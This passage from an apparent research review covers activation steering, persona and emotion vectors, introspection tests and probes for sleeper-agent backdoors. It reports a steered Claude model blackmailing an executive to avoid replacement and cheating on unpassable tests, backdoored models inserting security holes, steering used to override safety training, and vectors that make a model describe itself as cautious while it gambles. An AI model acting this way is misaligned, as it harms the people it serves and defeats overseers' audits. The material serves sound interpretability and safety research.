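| Equal lengths, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

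Every method weakened the traits, and only giving the vectors equal lengths kept the text coherent in both models. With four vectors, most methods produced text with little or no sign of the requested traits. With equal lengths, coherence rose as the researchers added vectors, possibly because the total push shrank. The formula gives each of four vectors only a quarter of α, so if they are perpendicular, the total push is half as long as with one vector. The strength therefore needs retuning whenever the number of traits changes.

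Cao and colleagues found that two related vectors, for power and wealth, strengthened each other. The vectors' geometry only partly predicts such interactions. In Raj's experiments, the cosine between two behaviours' vectors only weakly predicted whether steering one would raise or lower the other (a rank correlation of 0.29), and its size barely predicted how large the effect would be. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third one. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are among ordinary steering vectors.

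### Steering within a capability budget

Raj also asked how much a behaviour can change before the model loses too much of its general ability. The study covered seven behaviours in both directions in each of the four models, or 56 combinations. For each one, Raj first chose a layer, then the strength that changed the behaviour most without exceeding a fixed loss on three benchmarks: MMLU, the science questions in ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. A strength α was acceptable if, for every benchmark,

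lower confidence bound of the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

Here ε is the budget, set to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength of zero was always allowed. Raj then fixed the settings and checked both the behaviour and the benchmarks on new questions:

| Budget | Combinations with any steering | Combinations that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
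| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Across the selected settings, steering raised the probability of the desired option by an average of 12 percentage points on new questions. At the smallest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures were in preserving ability. Some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty, since a cautious confidence bound on the loss can exceed the 1-point limit even when the true loss is below it.

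The average effects were stable between the two sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This is consistent with the finding that some inputs move the wrong way, because an average can be stable while individual effects differ.

The effects also depended on the vector's direction. Three kinds of control vector had average effects close to zero: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated text as much as the real vector did. The last control follows *SteerCheck* (2026), which studies the comparisons needed to attribute an effect to a labelled direction.

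Steering that stays within a budget can still harm abilities the budget doesn't cover. With the 3-point settings, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points. The GSM8K result is imprecise because it is based on 64 problems per model, and only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear decrease. Still, it suggests that steering can impair multi-step reasoning even when multiple-choice scores hardly change.

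### Trying to switch off backdoors

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues consider someone who downloads a model from which a stranger has removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have names that advertise this change. The person who made the change could also have added a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

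Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a study of probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

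*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained so that the model's activations on triggered inputs match those of a clean model. An attacker who used one would make the task even harder, because a steering vector would have little difference to capture.

### Remedies

Better training prompts have so far done little to make steering more reliable. Braun's thesis compared seven types of prompt for computing steering vectors. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard with the others. Researchers can check the agreement and separation of the activations to see whether a vector is likely to fail, but this doesn't improve the vector.

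Combining steering with a prompt has worked better than steering alone. When Braun and colleagues also asked for the desired property in the prompt, a steering strength of 0.5 shifted the sentiment of summaries by about 0.5 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. The combination therefore gives strong control at strengths that do little damage to the text, though its advantage shrinks as the strength increases. At moderate strengths, it also got a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write toxic summaries, which neither method had achieved alone, so combining the two makes it easier to override safety training.

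## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning (2025 to 2026)

A developer who wants to change a model's behavior can usually prompt or fine-tune it, so steering has to offer something those methods don't. In early 2025, a survey of published papers found that representation engineering usually outperformed prompting, while a benchmark that tested the methods side by side found that prompting worked better.

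### What the surveys counted

Wehner and colleagues looked for papers that cited three early papers on steering, ran keyword searches, and checked the reference lists of relevant papers. A paper qualified if it identified how a trained language model represents a concept and then changed the model's intermediate representations to control its behaviour. This excluded methods that change only the input embeddings or the output probabilities. They aimed to find all qualifying papers up to the end of August 2024.

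The survey sorts identification methods by their source of information about the concept. Input reading records activations on texts that show the concept, as contrastive activation addition does. Output optimisation adjusts a vector or an adapter until the model produces the wanted text, as in bi-directional preference optimisation and ReFT. Unsupervised feature learning finds directions first and names them afterwards, as with sparse autoencoders. The difference in means did best in six of seven papers that compared ways of calculating a direction from contrasting activations.

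Wehner and colleagues also counted how often representation engineering did better or worse than other ways of controlling a model. The table gives numbers of papers:

| Compared with | Control: better / equal / worse | Keeping general abilities: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Changing output probabilities | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

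The comparison averages each paper's results over tasks and uses the strongest competing method of each type. It counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Only 35% of the papers reported how the intervention affected general abilities, so the figures on those abilities rest on few papers.

Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, treat reading and control as equally important, as Zou and colleagues did, but examine the assumptions behind the methods more closely. They think the evidence supports a weak linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, much better than a strong one, that all concepts are. If so, no single type of intervention will work for every concept. One of their examples of a non-linear representation is the board inside Othello-GPT, which Nanda and colleagues had already shown to be linear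 under different labels.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on the same concepts. It used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, so most are narrow topics or properties of a text, such as code with syntax errors.

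For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. The detection test measured how well a method could distinguish new texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult, for example using a related word in another sense.

In the steering test, the model had to answer ordinary requests while working the concept into its answers. A language model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

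score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero in any rating makes the overall score zero. A model that writes about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

The researchers used ten requests for each concept. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on five requests and scored the best strength on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the request. The table shows averages over both models and all layers. Detection is the probability that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

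| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear Artificial Tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
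| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting scored highest on steering, though its average was less than half of the maximum score. Most of its lead came from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07, compared with about 0.71 in the smaller one. ReFT-r1 did not improve with model size.

Simple supervised directions did best at detection, but this result is less impressive because a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914 (last row of the table). The texts evidently contained many telltale words, so the test provides little evidence about detecting concepts that a text expresses indirectly.

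Good detection also did not lead to good steering. The linear probe was almost as good as the difference in means at detection but far worse at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced together with the benchmark, tries to get both from one vector w of length one. It first scores the activation at each token:

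sᵢ = max(0, aᵢ · w)

During training, it takes the average s̄ of the k highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every activation:

aᵢ′ = aᵢ + s̄w

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, with the change applied) + λ Σ sᵢ

The first term makes the answer containing the concept more probable. The second sum pushes only the scores of tokens outside the top k towards zero. In training, the vector can therefore steer strongly only if it also responds strongly to some tokens. When the model is in use, the method adds w at a fixed strength, like an ordinary steering vector.

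### Why the tally and the benchmark disagree

The disagreement is partly about names, because the survey by Wehner and colleagues counts ReFT as representation engineering, while AxBench lists LoReFT, the main version of ReFT, with the fine-tuning methods. Under the survey's definition, representation engineering also beats LoRA and full fine-tuning on AxBench. The substantive disagreement is over prompting, which LoReFT beat in only one of the four settings, by 0.701 to 0.698.

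The tasks also differ. In the survey, 56 papers reported success in steering broad behaviours such as honesty or harmfulness, and only eight in steering the content of a text, which is almost all that AxBench tests. A prompt to mention a bridge is easy to write and follow. But safety training can make a model less likely to follow a prompt to be harmful, and a prompt to be truthful doesn't identify which of the model's beliefs are wrong. Prompting therefore probably has its greatest advantage on the kind of concept that AxBench tests.

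Comparisons also depend on the effort put into each method. Wu and colleagues gave each concept its own prompt, written by a capable model, and tuned the methods separately. According to Wehner and colleagues, papers that propose a method often compare it only with early methods that have since been surpassed. AxBench's labelled examples favour supervised methods such as ReFT-r1. Its autoencoders relied on automatic labels that often describe single words and miss broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the autoencoders' poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that autoencoders come close to LoRA's score on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. The learned directions can therefore steer well, but this way of finding them gives up the advantage of working without labels.

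Publication bias explains much of the rest. Of the 87 papers that the survey classified by purpose, 60 mainly proposed improvements to the methods and three mainly evaluated them. Researchers who propose a method have little reason to publish comparisons in which it does worse, and Wehner and colleagues warn that this biases their tally in favour of representation engineering. The tally shows that steering has outperformed at least one prompt on many tasks. For narrow topics, AxBench is better evidence of how steering and prompting compare when researchers put a fair amount of work into both.

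### Three attempts to catch up with prompting

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, blamed the training objective. Bi-directional preference optimisation compares the steered model with the original one, which discourages large changes. Steering often aims at answers that the original model would almost never give, such as a reply about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops this restraint. With L for the average log-probability per token, it computes

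Δ⁺ = β⁺L(answer with concept) − L(ordinary answer), with the vector added

Δ⁻ = β⁻L(ordinary answer) − L(answer with concept), with the direction removed

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

The weight β⁺ is at least 1 and grows when the original model assigns a much lower probability to the answer with the concept than to the ordinary one. β⁻ is also at least 1 and grows when the ordinary answer is much less likely. To get the opposite behaviour, RePS removes the activation's component along the vector if that component is positive, rather than subtracting the vector. Training also varies the steering strength at random.

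At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, a single vector trained with RePS scored 0.892, compared with 0.217 for bi-directional preference optimisation and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. The new loss accounts for only part of the gain, since a vector trained to make the wanted answers more likely, with the same random strengths and careful tuning, scored 0.788. In Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, RePS scored only 0.01 and 0.04 points higher than this simpler training, and prompting scored well above both.

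Using a separate vector for each concept also requires separate data and training for each one. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce the vectors. This network starts as a copy of the steered model's earlier layers. It takes a description of the concept and the steered model's activations on the user's request, and outputs a vector for that combination. It was trained on about 16,000 concepts to make the wanted answers more likely, while the steered model was kept frozen.

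In the 9-billion-parameter model, HyperSteer scored 1.091 on concepts from its training set, slightly above prompting's 1.075. On new concepts, it scored 0.934, below prompting's 1.091 but above ReFT-r1's score on its own training concepts. HyperSteer's score on new concepts kept rising with the number of training concepts. A version that did not take the user's request as input reached only 0.633, so much of the improvement comes from fitting the vector to the request. The resulting vector is more like a prompt that another network translates into activations than a fixed direction for a concept.

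Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does to the activations in the first place. They had a model answer under an instruction such as one to be sycophantic, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the prompt's own steering vector. Its length varied greatly, with strong changes at some tokens and almost none at others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their replacement for the prompt therefore computes a strength for each token:

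a′ = a + α · max(0, w · a + b) · z

This method is close to the contextual steering of Hsu and colleagues, but it trains z, w and b to reproduce the activations that the prompt produced, with the squared difference as the loss. Where possible, training uses only coherent answers in which the prompt worked, so steering can in principle outperform the prompt. The best version intervenes at every layer.

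The table compares these methods on AxBench's layer-20 concepts. Most of the steering methods change only that layer, but the LoReFT version of RePS changes four layers and the prompt-mimicking method changes every layer. Each method is tested on the concepts it was trained on, except in rows marked otherwise.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
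| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS, LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Prompt-mimicking | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompt-mimicking steering beat prompting in both models because it expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model the steered answers were noticeably less relevant to the request. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. At the same level of coherence as prompting, their method expressed the traits about as strongly in two Llama models (on a 100-point scale, 92.5 against 91.5 in one and 96.4 against 95.7 in the other) and more strongly in Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6).

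Most of this improvement came from training the vectors and using all layers, not from varying the strength by token. Constant vectors trained on the same target and applied at every layer scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 on the personas, while a difference-in-means vector at one layer scored between 29 and 35. Varying the strength mattered more when the method could change only one layer.

### Vectors trained to reason

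Fine-tuning has an obvious advantage over prompting when the aim is to teach a model a skill rather than steer it toward a topic. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a skill a model can gain from added vectors. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, added one vector at each layer, and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning to make correct final answers more likely. They report that vectors trained this way can match full fine-tuning. The model averaged 42.9% on six mathematics benchmarks with the vectors. Without them, it scored 24.8% when it always chose the most probable token and 14.3% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as it did in training.

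To see what the vectors do, they also trained vectors individually. A vector at the last layer alone raised accuracy with sampling from 14.3% to 29.4%. No later layer can process this vector, so it can only make certain tokens more likely, and it mainly made the answer begin with "To". Starting the unsteered model's answer with that word raised accuracy to 25.5%, about three quarters of the improvement. Vectors at middle layers raised accuracy more, and no single word explains their effect.

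The method depends on what the model can already do. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector raised accuracy under sampling by only three points, from 11.7% to 14.7%. The gains in Qwen are large for so few trained parameters, but Qwen improves by more than ten points when its answer starts with "To", so it must have had much of the ability beforehand. It is debatable whether the method is an alternative to fine-tuning, because adding a constant vector at each layer amounts to changing the model's biases, and developers also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune reasoning models.

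### Where steering has the advantage

The case for steering is clearest when users will try to get around a rule. Wu, Yu and colleagues first found that prompting kept a concept out of the answers better than RePS vectors did in all four models. They then trained vectors for 20 rules and had users tell the model to ignore its instructions. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the vector scored 0.734 out of 2, compared with 0.275 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it. A model that follows instructions well will also follow an attacker's instruction to ignore the rule, but a user cannot cancel a vector by asking. The vector's advantage depended on the layer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the 0.561 for an instruction placed before the message.

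Steering can also strengthen a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format, such as the number of sections, on four models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. With prompting alone, the models followed 62% to 86% of the instructions. Adding a token-dependent vector at one layer raised this to 83% to 93%, while coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100. Wehner and colleagues' survey includes four papers that tested combining steering with prompting or another method, and in all four the combination gave more control than either method alone.

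The case for steering over fine-tuning is weaker. A small dataset favours some trained interventions, such as LoReFT, but not steering vectors in general. In the survey, representation engineering won every comparison that used fewer than 500 training examples. In AxBench, however, the methods had only 144 examples per concept, and LoRA still steered better than ReFT-r1 and much better than the difference in means.

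For a topic or style that a person can describe in a sentence, prompting remains the better first choice in a capable model. It needs no training and works on models whose weights are not public. Among methods that don't use a second network, only one beat prompting on AxBench in the 9-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.045 points higher out of a possible 2, after training vectors at every layer for every concept.

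## Personality traits, emotions and self-reports as directions (2025 to 2026)

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways its developers didn't intend, and they need a way to measure a trait to notice when it changes. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced an automatic method for making a vector for any trait described in words. They used it to track how traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts changed during training.

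### From a description to a persona vector

The user supplies the name of a trait and a short description. A language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and writes questions whose answers could reveal the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions. Another language model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the method drops answers that don't match their instruction. It then averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer. The persona vector v is the mean activation for answers with the trait minus the mean for answers without it.

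The persona vector method records activations while the model writes in character, rather than at an answer letter as contrastive activation addition does. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as the counterpart to character training, which shapes a model's personality through its training examples.

To follow a trait through fine-tuning, researchers run the model on the same prompts before and after training and project the change in its average activation onto the vector, scaled to length one:

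shift = (a_after − a_before) · v

Across many fine-tuned models, this shift correlated strongly with how much the models' answers showed the trait, even when the change was an unintended effect of the training data.

Similar arithmetic can flag data before anyone trains on them. The model writes its own answer to each prompt in the dataset, and the method compares the two answers:

score = (a(answer in the dataset) − a(model's own answer)) · v

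A high score means the dataset's answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would. Chen and colleagues found that they could use this score to identify both datasets and single examples that would lead to unwanted traits.

If a trait has already appeared, a developer can subtract its vector whenever the model runs, with the usual side effects of steering. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the vector during training and removing it once training ended. Because the added vector already pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, the training loss puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. This method limited the trait and damaged general abilities less than subtracting the vector after training.

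### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Zou and colleagues had found a separate cluster of activations for each of six emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice. The stories could not use the emotion's name or a direct synonym.

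They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average over all emotions. To remove accidental features, they recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the principal components that explained half the variance in those activations, and projected these components out of every vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

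The two directions along which the emotion vectors vary most resemble dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions, pleasantness and intensity. The first accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a human study, values along this direction correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second accounts for 15% of the variance and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and they expect a simple model of word meanings would show something similar.

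A better test keeps the words nearly constant. When a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, the "terrified" vector activates more strongly in late layers if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. Early layers show no clear difference, so the model must combine the number with its context before the vector activates.

The vectors track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. Their values on the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply, correlate at 0.87 with their values during the reply, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. The model uses nearly the same vectors for the current speaker's emotions, whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or an invented character. It uses a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a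 probe to detect a character's emotion when the text doesn't express it. The probe did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they don't treat its results as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

### Desperation and blackmail

The best-known experiment puts the model in the role of an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognises the scenario as a test too often to ever resort to blackmail. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive, in per cent:

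| Vector | Strength −0.05 | No steering | Strength +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0 | 22 | 72 |
| Calm | 66 | 22 | 0 |

Results for other emotions suggest that the effect on blackmail depends on more than whether an emotion is positive or negative. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail rarer. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made it more common, but at higher strengths the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as blackmail. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, and the model voiced few moral reservations.

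The vectors also predict behaviour to some extent without steering. Across six versions of the scenario, the "desperate" vector was more active on the prompts that led to more blackmail. Six prompts are few, and the scenario is contrived, but steering produced a similar pattern on programming tasks. The researchers gave the model seven tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts with the "desperate" vector subtracted at a strength of 0.1, and in about 70% with it added. In the published example, the steered model cheats without any sign of desperation in its text, so someone who only read the transcript would miss the cause.

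Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more likely to go along with users' false beliefs, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts lead the model to act somewhat like a person who has those emotions. They say this does not imply subjective experience, and they leave open whether a model could have any. They suggest that the model learned the representations to predict what people in texts will do, and that it reuses them when it writes as the assistant. They also note that human emotions depend on a body and usually persist over time, and they found neither feature in the model.

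*World Properties without World Models* (2026) disputes a more basic claim, that the vectors stand for emotion concepts rather than for vocabulary. A story can avoid the word "desperate" and still be full of words that often appear near it, as in one of the original examples, about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. Because the original stories are not public, the paper repeated the procedure on new ones, replacing the model's activations with averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context. These averages could also identify the emotion, even on new topics and when the stories were not allowed to name it. The word vectors for the emotion names alone achieved most of this performance.

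This criticism weakens the evidence from the stories, but the Tylenol test is harder to explain by vocabulary because only a number changes. It also doesn't weaken the steering results, since the model may still use a direction that someone could have found with a dictionary.

### The same push on answers and on actions

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector for a trait changes both how a model describes itself and what it does. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and risks a loss by going too far. They measured self-reports with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. The models did the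 games and the questionnaires in separate conversations, so that an answer to one could not influence the other.

They made vectors in nine ways. Some came from instructions to play a game boldly or cautiously. Some came from comparing situations in which the model itself would take many cards with those in which it would take few. Others came from descriptions of people who like risk, including one made with the persona vector method. The rest came from profiles that were based on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, and didn't mention risk.

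Kocielnik and colleagues measured each effect as a swing, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector at the same strength. They divided it by the standard deviation of the swings from random directions and counted it only if it lay more than 3.5 such units from the random average. The table gives the median swing for each source:

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Questionnaires |
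|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

A persona vector can make a model describe itself as bold without changing its choices. The vectors from descriptions and profiles changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations with a game. Raising the strength to as much as eight times the standard setting still did not change behaviour.

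The game instructions appeared to move both, but mostly through trivial shortcuts. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" also pushes the model toward large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for such shortcuts, including quantities and task wording, and projected them out of the steering vectors. Only 32% of the instructions' effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for the vectors from the model's own choices.

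The directions that moved behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-reports, so the two can be combined at will. With B for a behaviour vector and S for a self-report vector, both of length one, the researchers computed

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

and rescaled the result. With s = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% in every model. It is therefore possible to make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambles, which is bad news for anyone who audits models with questionnaires.

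It is less clear that the behaviour vectors represent risk-taking at all. Those derived from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them from one game to the other, so they may encode a way of playing one game. The evidence that trait descriptions don't affect behaviour is stronger than the evidence for two separate dispositions.

That finding also seems to conflict with the emotion study, in which vectors made from stories changed what Claude did. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Claude is a much more capable model, and it reasoned in writing before it acted, so an emotional tone could influence the outcome at many points. Kocielnik and colleagues read a single decision from the probabilities of the possible answers. They studied only one trait and did not test longer tasks.

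### Asking a model about its own activations

Self-reports would be more useful if a model could detect changes to its own internal state. Conversation alone cannot show whether it can, because models are trained on human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore used concept injection, a method in which the researcher creates an internal state with known content and asks the model about it.

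The vector for a word is the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about" that word, minus the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector from just before this question until the end of the reply. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes cases where the model inferred the injection from its own odd output.

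At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never falsely claimed to detect one in 100 trials. When a model failed to detect an injection, its answer often still reflected the injected concept. With the vector for "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

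To check whether an injected vector simply makes the model say "yes" more often, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no", and found that injection did not increase affirmative answers. Random vectors had to be much longer before the model reported an injection, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated prompt. When asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that reply, the model replied that it had intended the word and gave a reason. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it meant to say something.

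Lindsey's definition of introspection requires a model's report to be accurate and to depend, through an internal route, on the state it describes. The model must also represent that it is in that state, so that the report reflects more than a tendency to say a particular word. He did not directly show that models meet this last requirement, and he warns that the mechanism could be shallow. The model's vivid accounts of how an injected thought feels may be invented.

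### Simpler explanations

Two ordinary effects could together explain most cases in which a model correctly reports a vector added to its activations. A strong, out-of-place vector disturbs the computation, which may be enough to make the model say that something is unusual. Like any steering vector, it also makes its concept more likely to appear in the text, which could lead the model to name that concept.

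Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found evidence for the first half of this account. Models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of the input text, so they seem to detect that something is odd, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so passing the test doesn't require access to internal states. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection to require such access. Under their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same computation or less.

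Results on open models are mixed at best. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injections in open models also shift answers to unrelated questions, and argues that these models fail the stricter criteria for introspection. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports a failure in one of the largest open models and asks which kind of post-training produces the ability to introspect. Lindsey had found that base models made many false claims and showed no net ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also traces the ability to post-training, and reports that standard prompts elicit less of it than the model has.

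In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) present evidence that a model can report and reason with only a small set of its representations, while most of its processing is automatic. If so, a model's ability to report a vector may depend on whether the vector lies within that set. This could also explain why a vector can change a model's choices in a game without changing how the model describes itself, though nobody has tested that link.

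Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviews a year of such experiments and repeats them on a wide range of models. It also examines how far models' answers depend on a trained habit of denying that they have mental states, since this habit can hide an ability to introspect just as easily as eagerness to please can fake it. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection. This doesn't prove that Claude's reports have the same causes, because outsiders can't alter the activations of the closed models that did best. But Shiller argues that the burden of proof now lies with the researchers who can alter them.

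## Reading internals to monitor and audit models (2024 to 2026)

A model's description of itself is weak evidence about its internal state, so developers also read the activations directly. In 2024 they were testing this on models in which they had deliberately planted faults. By January 2026, Google had added probes to Gemini to detect misuse, and Anthropic had run such a probe on a month of live Claude traffic.

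### Probes for sleeper agents

Sleeper agents are models in which researchers have planted a backdoor. One built by Anthropic wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. In a 2024 study, Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict the security holes before the model wrote any code.

The researchers built the probe from only two short texts, neither of which mentioned code or dates. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The resulting vector had an AUROC of 99.3%, the probability that a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour scores higher than one that doesn't. Other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also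 gave AUROCs above 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

The control experiments make this less surprising. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the vector separated nothing, as it should. But questions unrelated to danger, with an obvious true answer, gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Finding that random direction requires labelled triggers, so it isn't a usable detector, but its score shows how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie. Just before the middle of the network, activations on coding prompts varied mainly by whether the model was about to insert a flaw.

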